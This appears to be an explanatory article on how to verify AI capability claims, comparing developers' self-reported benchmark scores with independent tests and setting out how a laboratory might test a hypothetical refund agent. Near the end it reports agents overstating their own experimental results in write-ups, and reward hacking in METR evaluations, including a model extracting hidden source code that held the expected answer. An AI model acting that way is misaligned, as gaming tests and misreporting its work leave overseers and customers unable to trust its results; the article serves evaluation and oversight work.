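# Verifying claims about what AI systems can do, and what operators' own figures are worth

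## What is a capability claim, and what counts as verifying it?

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI system does a given task, under given conditions, at a given level of success. Most of these claims come from companies with something to sell, either developers, which train AI models, or operators, which run AI systems as a service and answer for the results. One company is often both. Their figures appear in launch announcements, sales material and bids for contracts, and buyers, raters and regulators have to decide how far to believe them. A claim is unverified if nobody except its maker has checked it. It may well be true, but a reader can't tell from the figure alone.

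Suppose an operator sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks through software tools without needing a person to approve each step. This one reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and approves or refuses the request. The operator says it decides 95% of requests correctly.

### The elements of a claim

Nobody could check that sentence as it stands, although it sounds precise. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) jointly publish the rules for bodies that check claims. Their standard 17029, *Conformity assessment* (2019), sets a minimum: a claim should be "clearly identifiable and capable of consistent evaluation or measurement". A claim about an AI system needs seven elements to meet that minimum.

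| Element | A checkable version for the refund agent | What happens if the operator omits it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The agent's release number and the exact model inside it | The checker may test a different product |
| Harness | The prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around the model | A rebuilt copy may do better or worse than the one on sale |
| Task | Approve or refuse refund requests on clothing orders | "Refund requests" could mean only the easy ones |
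| Conditions | Messages in English, access to order history, no human help | Staff may have settled the hard cases |
| Measure | Agreement with trained reviewers who apply the shop's written policy | Nobody can say which decisions were errors |
| Success level | 95%, with the number of requests and the margin of error | A lucky run on forty requests looks like a long record |
| Date | Requests received in June 2026 | Nobody knows whether the figure describes today's agent |

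Buyers cannot be sure even that a service runs the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares official services with "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. Two of the resold models failed a fingerprinting check, a test of the model's identity, and scored far below the official versions on a mathematics competition. Another passed the check and stayed close to the official accuracy. Price did not indicate whether the buyer got the real model.

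The evidence on harnesses is more mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of software tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in another. In the standardised harness, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other, so changing the harness moved one model's score by about twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the six. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between harnesses for nine models, and 39.2 points for a tenth.

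Some of this is probably noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that earlier comparisons mostly ran each pairing of model and harness once, so they ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness flipped the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness also flipped 13%. On a larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Particular pairings still mattered a good deal. One harness trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 with another.

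A reader therefore cannot apply a standard discount to a claim that omits the harness, since the harness may have little or no effect on the result, or may raise or lower it a lot. The refund agent is also a harder case than the ones Liu and Han tested, because they used general-purpose harnesses as shipped, whereas an operator builds its own and connects it to each shop's order records. In an earlier comparison that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

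Liu and Han's early runs also show why a capability claim should include the test conditions. The agents had web access, and in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models the agent fetched the published fix from the code-hosting site GitHub. A pass rate from these runs would have been accurate as a count but would have measured programming skill poorly, so the researchers discarded the runs and cut off the network.

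For the refund agent, most of the difficulty is in defining "correctly". It could mean that the decision matched the shop's written policy, that it matched what experienced staff would have done, or only that the customer did not appeal. The last definition can make the agent look more accurate than it is, because plenty of people with a good case never appeal. The score also depends on which requests are counted, since an agent that hands awkward requests to staff may reach 95% on the ones it keeps. It should also be compared with a simple baseline. In a shop where nine requests in ten deserve approval, a program that approved everything would score 90%.

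Published results rarely include all of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and checked whether the minimum information needed to rerun each evaluation had been reported. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For tests of agents, the evaluation's plan and limits were always missing. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outside party had reported, developers filled in none of the basic fields and outsiders filled in 16.6%.

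The 96.5% figure overstates how many results cannot be checked. The details most often missing are the setting that controls a model's randomness and the limit on the length of its answers, and a tester could often guess both without much harm. An unnamed harness or an undefined measure is a worse gap. In the same survey, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party, so readers have no second figure to compare it with.

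### From a test score to competence at a job

An operator may also support its claim about an agent indirectly, by citing the underlying model's high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. This assumes both that the agent performs as well as the model does on its own and that success on the benchmark's tasks carries over to the tasks in the claim.

One inference is from a model's score to the performance of the deployed system. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, objects that leaderboards credit the model with results that are a property of the harness and environment as a whole. It proposes that every submission state the model, harness version, environment and dataset version. The shop is buying the whole agent, so a score for the model is evidence about only one component of what it is buying.

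The other leap is from performance on a test to performance on the job. The most usable guide to it is *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The brief tells readers to establish what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. It separates a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract and needs indirect evidence. The share of refund decisions that follow written policy is a criterion, while "good judgement with customers" is a construct. A seller who measures the first and then claims the second has changed the claim without adding evidence.

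Their worked case is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. They set three claims, each broader than the last, against the same high score:

- The system accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The benchmark mostly supports this.
- It accurately answers graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, because GPQA covers three sciences and only one question format.
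- It has general reasoning ability at graduate level. The benchmark largely fails to support this, since it contains no reasoning tasks from outside science and nothing ties the score to other measures of reasoning.

These verdicts are the researchers' judgement, and they call their scoring subjective. The method is still useful because it lets them accept a narrow claim when a broad one fails. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the longer paper behind the brief, argues more generally that the wider the gap between what a tester measured and what a seller claims, the more evidence the seller must provide.

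The brief lists five kinds of validity to check, and they apply fairly easily to refunds. Content validity is whether the test covered the relevant cases, such as damaged goods, late returns and suspected fraud. Criterion validity is whether the results agree with an accepted standard, perhaps the decisions of trained reviewers. Construct validity is in doubt if the agent has learned to recognise stock phrases in complaints instead of weighing the facts. External validity is whether a result from a clothing shop in June holds for an electronics shop in January. Consequential validity concerns what people do with the score. If a shop abolishes appeals because of the 95%, customers who were wrongly refused can't challenge the decision.

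Benchmark designers often don't clearly define what they are measuring. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found very few that measured capabilities rigorously. About half of the papers gave no clear definition of what they set out to measure, according to the reviewers' article in Transformer, *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*. In draft guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends automated benchmarks for evaluators short of time or expertise, but accepts that these benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

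A capability claim can also extend from past results to future ones. ISO/IEC 17029 uses "verification" only for claims about results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about an intended future use. A checker can verify that the agent decided 95% of June's requests correctly. The claim that it will do the same for a new customer next year is a forecast, and a checker can confirm only that it is plausible.

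### Why buyers cannot simply see for themselves

For many products, none of this would matter much, because the buyer would soon find out whether the seller's claims were true. Economists classify goods by how easily buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives petrol as an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows, and clothes as a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying. Wine is an experience good, whose quality becomes clear when the buyer drinks it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. The standard example, discussed in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), is a car repair, after which the owner knows that the car runs again but still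 does not know whether it needed the new part.

The refund agent is partly an experience good, because within a week the shop knows how fast it answers, how often it asks staff for help and how much money it pays out. It is harder for the shop to tell whether the agent decides correctly. A customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to mention it, and some of those whom the agent wrongly refuses will shop elsewhere without complaining.

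*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) also classes AI models sold as a service as credence goods, and adds that the market increasingly includes many small providers with little reputation to lose. But the difficulty of checking such goods is more practical than fundamental. The shop could find out how good the agent is by having its staff decide every request again, but that would defeat the purpose of buying it. Deciding only a sample again takes far less work. The practical question is who should do that work, and how.

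### Who checks, and what they do

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) provides a settled vocabulary for this, which sorts checks by the position of whoever carries them out.

A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the product, as when the operator's engineers score the agent on last month's requests. The check is still first-party if the operator hires a consultant but controls the work. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product. The shop might run the agent for a month and have staff decide a sample of the requests again. The law firm Reed Smith advises buyers to run such pilots with several suppliers and real-world data. ISO and IEC also count consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators as second parties, though most people would call a regulator independent.

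A third-party check requires a body that is independent of the provider and has no stake as a user, such as a laboratory that tests the agent on requests the operator has never seen. This is what people in AI usually mean by an independent test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme of this kind that NIST launched in 2026. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on test data the developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

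The vocabulary also separates the activities. Testing means determining a characteristic by a set procedure, for example running 500 old requests through the agent and counting the decisions that match the reviewers'. Auditing means collecting information and judging how far stated requirements are met, for example reading the operator's logs to see whether a person reviewed every large refusal, as the contract requires. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets such requirements. A certifier could confirm, for instance, that the operator's handling of complaints follows a published standard. When the operator issues the statement itself, the term is "declaration". Accreditation covers the certifier or the laboratory, not the refund agent. An accreditation body attests that the certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent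 in its work.

Testing is the only one of these activities that produces a success rate. An auditor or certifier compares what they find with written requirements. Unless one of those requirements specifies how often refund decisions must be right, their approval does not make the 95% figure more credible. Standard 17029 allows an operator's internal department to verify the operator's own claim, so a buyer who reads "verified" still has to find out who did the checking.

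### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence about a refund agent reaches the buyer in five forms. A self-reported result gives the figure that the developer or operator chose to publish, with as much of the method as it chose to disclose. An independent test shows how the agent decided the tester's cases, in the tester's set-up, on the days of the test. A compliance record shows that an organisation met a rule or standard, or that someone found it in breach. A dispute record contains the decisions that somebody noticed and cared enough to contest, and how each case ended. A reputation score adds up the ratings that other users or software agents have left in a registry.

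## How far do self-reported results differ from independent ones?

When an outside party reruns a well-known test on the same model, it tends to get a score close to the developer's. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, checked this on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science benchmark with 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. For each of eight developers, the group took the best model it had tested and compared its own score with the published one. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025.

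| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
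| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps between the published and independent scores is statistically significant. On average, the published scores are 0.7 points higher. The published figure for Mistral Large came from an outside evaluator whose result Mistral endorsed. Without it, the average gap is 1.1 points.

With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a single gap has to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant, so the test could have missed a developer adding 3 points to its score. If the errors in the seven developers' own figures are independent, averaging those figures narrows the uncertainty to about one point and puts the typical inflation between −1 and +3 points. That range rules out large exaggeration across these developers on this benchmark.

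A score of 73% on 198 randomly drawn questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points, as the table shows for Opus 4.1. But both sides asked the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy or hard set would have moved both scores together. Comparing the answers question by question could therefore reveal much smaller gaps between their results.

More recently, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also reproduced the developers' GPQA Diamond scores for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Both models score about 90%, so their developers had little room to exaggerate.

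### Larger gaps on other benchmarks

Two testers can easily get similar scores on GPQA Diamond, because each item is just a question, four possible answers and a short instruction, and the model needs no tools. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the open model gpt-oss had average scores from 74% to 80% under different instructions and randomness settings, and that this range was within random variation.

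A broader comparison, *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), found a larger gap. It used three databases to match 194 pairs of scores, each with one figure from the developer and one from an outside tester. The developers' figures were 5.0 points higher on average. SPAR, the research fellowship behind the project, reports a 95% confidence interval of 3.51 to 6.55 points and no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

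How much of this gap is exaggeration depends on how the results were matched. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model grouped the different names that the databases use for the same model or benchmark, and judged whether the two testers had used the same set-up when the records did not settle the matter. The records seldom settle it, because developers almost never publish their settings. Part of the 5-point gap probably reflects better prompts and harnesses on the developer's side.

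The project's own audit found 27 methodological problems, including arbitrary cut-offs for outliers and a bias towards the reasoning versions of models. The methodology page also describes a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which contradicts an average gap of 5.0. The study is reasonable evidence that developers' scores tend to be higher than independent ones, but its estimate of the gap's size is provisional.

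In their survey of published results, Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. The scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these groups (51.9%). The rate was 7.2% among all pairs of model and benchmark with results from more than one party.

These counts are consistent with the close agreement on GPQA Diamond because they cover many benchmarks and whatever set-ups the testers used, and they include differences in either direction. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. If two careful testers' scores each have an independent standard error of 3 points, the scores will differ by more than 5 points about 24% of the time.

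Developers are the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general-ability benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The reassuring comparisons come from a short multiple-choice test, but a shop buying a refund agent needs evidence about a system that uses tools over many steps, where the harness has more influence and outside checks are scarcer.

### How an accurate figure can mislead

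In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), the safety researcher Lawrence Chan argued that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct, but headline claims are often misleading. He attributed the problem mostly to which results a company picks and what it compares them with.

A developer has dozens of benchmarks to choose from and can leave out those on which its model does badly. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Some of this variation is legitimate, since image models need different tests from coding models. But a buyer can't compare two rivals on a benchmark that only one of them reports. GPQA Diamond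 is among the few in wide use, which is partly why outsiders can check scores on it so easily.

The choice of benchmarks made a large difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old when CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results.

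The scores on individual benchmarks are more informative than the overall lag. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which an agent rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and a different set of benchmarks would give a different estimate of the lag. Even so, DeepSeek could report a correct GPQA score and lead readers to overestimate the model's other abilities.

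GLM-5.2 is a similar case. Its developer, Z.ai, called it the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) for coding. On PortBench, however, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6, which contradicts Z.ai's comparison with Opus.

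The rivals' scores need checking as well. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4's scores from March 2023. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, was already on sale, and Chan found that it beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both. He still thought Opus was slightly better. OpenAI later advertised a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with a prompt asking the model to reason step by step. Its rivals were tested without that prompt, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% without it.

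Copying rivals' scores is still common. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports, and only 8 gave results from rerunning the rival models under a single set-up. Eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Language models did the coding, and no person has yet checked it in full.

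#### Choosing the best run

An operator can also overstate performance without falsifying anything, by publishing an unusually good run. Suppose the refund agent really decides 93% of requests correctly, but its score varies between test runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the operator runs the test five times and publishes the highest score, the expected figure is 95.3%, because the highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.3 points in this case. With ten runs, the expected increase would be 3.1 points.

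Allowing several attempts at each problem also raises a score. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro made two runs through 48 very hard mathematics problems and solved six each time, or 13%. Together, the two runs solved eight different problems, or 17%. The higher figure is fair if the customer can also try twice and can recognise the right answer. A shop that could tell which of two conflicting refund decisions was correct would have little need for an agent to make them.

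#### Contamination

Test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well by recalling answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this problem, known as contamination, can inflate benchmark scores. Rerunning the benchmark does not reveal contamination, because the outside tester puts the same questions to the same model and gets the same inflated result. The agreement on GPQA Diamond therefore shows that developers reported their scores honestly, but not that the models could answer new questions equally well.

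Fresh or private questions are a better check. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker performance on PortBench could mean that it was trained on the public benchmarks. It could also mean that the model is good at answering science questions but poor at long programming tasks, so the gap alone does not prove contamination.

### Two disputed scores: o3 and Llama 4

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics on which most rivals scored about 2%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%.

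The two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI's figure came from a pre-release version of o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing time, and that OpenAI's test had 180 problems while Epoch's had 290.

The change in problems cannot explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. Even if the larger set of 290 kept all 180 and o3 failed every new problem, those 45 would give it a score of 15.5%. The released model was weaker, had less help from the harness and computing time, or both.

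OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch later measured, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, but the announcement emphasized the higher one. Other evidence also suggested that the released o3 differed from the preview. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning benchmark, found that the released model did significantly worse on it than the preview had, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

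The smaller o3-mini had shown a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath with a programming tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% with its own harness, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had also commissioned most of the benchmark and could see most of the solutions. None of these scores is comparable with current ones, because in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

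The dispute over Llama 4 was about which model was tested. LMArena is a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, an experimental version of the Maverick model ranked second, but *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that Meta had tuned this version for conversation and had not released it. LMArena then tested the version people could download, which ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

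The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta had labelled the tested model "Experimental" and that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and the site changed its policies. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported.

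Llama 4 Maverick is also one of the eight models in the GPQA comparison. Meta's figure of 69.8% was within the margin of error of the independent 67%, so a buyer who checked only that score would have found nothing wrong. One successful check is weak evidence that a developer's other figures are accurate, particularly when those figures may come from another version of the model.

### Claims about products in use

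The gaps can be much larger for finished products, which often have no public benchmark that an outsider could rerun. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. Guessing would score 50% on an even mix of human and AI writing.

The FTC's explanation was that the tool's training did not match its market. Workado said it had trained the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the complaint alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively. If so, a high score on essays would have been weak evidence of the tool's accuracy on a company's web pages. Workado settled, and an order that became final in August 2025 requires it to have reliable evidence for claims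 of this kind.

Hospitals had a similar experience with a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built the model into its software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

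The researchers measured how well Epic's sepsis model ranked patients by risk. The usual statistic is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.0. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

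One reason for the difference may be that the model's predictions reflected what doctors already suspected. Patients are easier to identify as high-risk once a doctor has ordered tests or antibiotics, but an alert at that stage is of little use. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) counted only the predictions made before treatment began and found that the Epic model did about as well as chance. Epic had disputed the 2021 findings. In 2022 it revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, according to the health news site STAT.

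Neither case shows the typical gap between self-reported and independent results for AI products, because regulators and researchers pick products they have reason to doubt, and confirmed claims rarely make the news. The cases do show that a product can be on sale, and in Epic's case in use at many hospitals, while its published accuracy is far from what customers get. The refund agent is closer to these products than to a model answering GPQA questions, because its operator chooses the test requests, defines a correct decision, and may have built the agent for shops quite unlike the buyer's.

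### When the independent score is too low

A developer's figure can be higher than an outsider's because the outsider failed to draw out the model's best performance, a task testers call elicitation. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems with a prompt from its developer, Z.ai, that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without the prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. Z.ai's figures would have looked exaggerated to an outside tester who did not know about the prompt.

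The effect is often larger for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Epoch AI reports that switching only the harness changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On tau-bench, which simulates customer service, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one. Tau-bench is fairly close to the refund agent's job, so an outside test of that agent could be badly wrong if the tester connected it carelessly.

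Some low scores come from technical faults. Many testers reach open models through hosting companies, and Epoch found hosts that returned empty replies, cut answers short or refused requests when busy. Epoch counted these failures as wrong answers in its experiment. The hosts did worse with newer models, the ones buyers most want tested.

Independent testers have to choose between running every model in the same standard harness, which makes the models easier to compare but may hold some of them back, and giving each model its best available harness, which shows more of what it can do but makes the comparison less even. A shop should prefer a test of the agent exactly as the operator will install it, because the shop won't be using a handicapped or specially tuned version.

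Independent results also go out of date. *Frontier Lag* (2026) measures this problem by comparing the models in academic studies with the most capable model available on the date of each evaluation. A study of an older model may be accurate about that model, and it understates what AI can do only if the reader applies the result to a newer one.

### Reports written by the agents themselves

AI agents increasingly run experiments and write up the results, which adds another source of self-reported figures. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated these results.

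This result comes from one task and two models, so it doesn't establish a general rate of exaggeration. But it gives operators a reason to calculate success rates from stored records rather than from an agent's own summary. If the refund agent reports each month that it resolved 95% of requests correctly, and the shop copies that figure into a brochure, the shop may be making a false claim in good faith. To check the figure, the shop would need the underlying decisions and someone other than the agent to judge them.

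## What can an independent test establish?

Suppose the shop asks an independent laboratory to check whether the refund agent decides 95% of requests correctly, and that the laboratory is competent and gains nothing from either result, although buyers can't take that for granted. How much the test can establish depends largely on choices the laboratory makes before it sees any of the agent's decisions.

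### Fixing the claim

The laboratory should write down the claim, the definition of a correct decision and the rule for reading the result before it starts the test. If it chooses the definition afterwards, it can too easily pick one that makes the agent pass or fail. The laboratory also needs to know what kind of claim it is testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, distinguishes three kinds and recommends a different harness for each.

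| Kind of claim | Example for refunds | Suitable harness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can decide 95% of requests correctly when well equipped | The strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build |
| Comparison | This agent decides more requests correctly than a rival does | The same requests, scoring and budget for both, in a shared harness or a fixed set of standard ones |
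| Safeguard | The agent's protections stop people from tricking it into paying | A set-up that matches the strongest attacker the claim covers |

The playbook comes from a developer, and developers benefit when testers try hard to get a model's best performance. The distinction still explains how two very different figures can both be accurate. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With an adapter for the provider's own system, it scored 99.9%, the figure OpenAI's announcement highlighted (EconoTimes, 2026). The lower score is the better basis for comparing Astra with other models in the standard harness, while the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do.

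The refund claim is a capability claim about a finished product, so the laboratory should use the operator's own harness. OpenAI similarly asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, the agent interface its customers are likely to use.

Repeating the operator's own test would be cheaper, but it would establish less. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes replication, which can expose errors in how a developer ran a test, from a review of whether the test measures what the developer says it measures. If the operator counted every unappealed decision as correct, a laboratory that replicated the test would get the same flattering figure.

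### Choosing the requests and confirming the version

The test requests must be new to the operator. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), which tested AI on research mathematics, used ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The laboratory can more easily draw 200 requests at random from those that customers sent after the operator released the current version. If staff pick the requests instead, the score will depend on what they find interesting. For rare but costly cases, such as organised fraud, the laboratory can draw an extra sample and report it separately.

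It will also need some practice requests, not counted towards the score, to make sure that the agent can reach the order records and that its answers come back complete. METR, a research organisation that measures AI agents' abilities, works this way. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a harness and fix technical faults on a small development set, then run the agent on a separate, larger test set.

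Past requests are risky to use as test cases because the shop has already decided them. If the order record shows that the shop paid the refund, the agent can read the answer instead of working it out. The laboratory therefore has to restore each record to its state on the day the customer wrote.

The laboratory then has to confirm that it is testing the version on sale. Frontier Model Forum notes that replication may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, and that both are often hard to get. Using an ordinary customer account helps, because it gives the operator less opportunity to supply a specially prepared agent. The laboratory can also record the version number at the start and end of the test, and repeat some requests after the shop has installed the agent. A few different answers would prove little, because models vary from run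 to run, but a large change would be a reason to stop and ask questions.

### How much computing to allow

An agent often does better on a task when it is allowed to work longer. Testers usually limit this work by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. OpenAI reports that performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. A score from such a test is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

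How much a larger token budget helps depends on the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering benchmarks. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A refund agent gets little feedback of that kind, so its accuracy may level off early.

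Testers sometimes set a low token limit on purpose. AISI and METR both estimate "time horizons", the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. In one series of cyber tests, AISI capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens and used a simple harness, knowing that this would understate the models' abilities. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The cap also made the models comparable. But the underestimate was large, since raising the budget to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

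The refund agent should be tested with the budget its operator provides in normal service, and the report should state the cost as well as the score. In its October results, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, a harness that combines several models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. A shop that pays for each decision might reasonably prefer the cheaper system.

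### Scoring blind and looking for shortcuts

People who know which answers came from the product under test may mark them more kindly or more harshly. First Proof gave anonymised solutions to about 30 expert referees, who scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In a test of a refund agent, trained reviewers can decide each request under the shop's written policy before they see what the agent did. At that stage they should also set aside any requests that nobody could decide, perhaps because a photograph is missing.

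The laboratory then needs to read a sample of the agent's working records, because an agent can earn a score through a shortcut without doing the task. Testers call this reward hacking. When METR evaluated GPT-5.4, the raw results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, and removing these cut the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

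METR had more trouble with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) describes the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, among other tricks. Three ways of treating the cheating gave three very different time horizons:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
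| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It usually counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for a customer who wants honest work, but an agent that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it properly. Readers learn much more from seeing that the estimates disagree than they would from the 11.3-hour figure alone.

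OpenAI also advises evaluators to report refusals, leaked answers and faulty tasks, along with the number of results each affected. These checks take time. METR makes six runs of each task, about 1,000 in all, and could in theory finish them in a day, but with repairs and human review the process takes at least one or two weeks.

### How many requests are enough?

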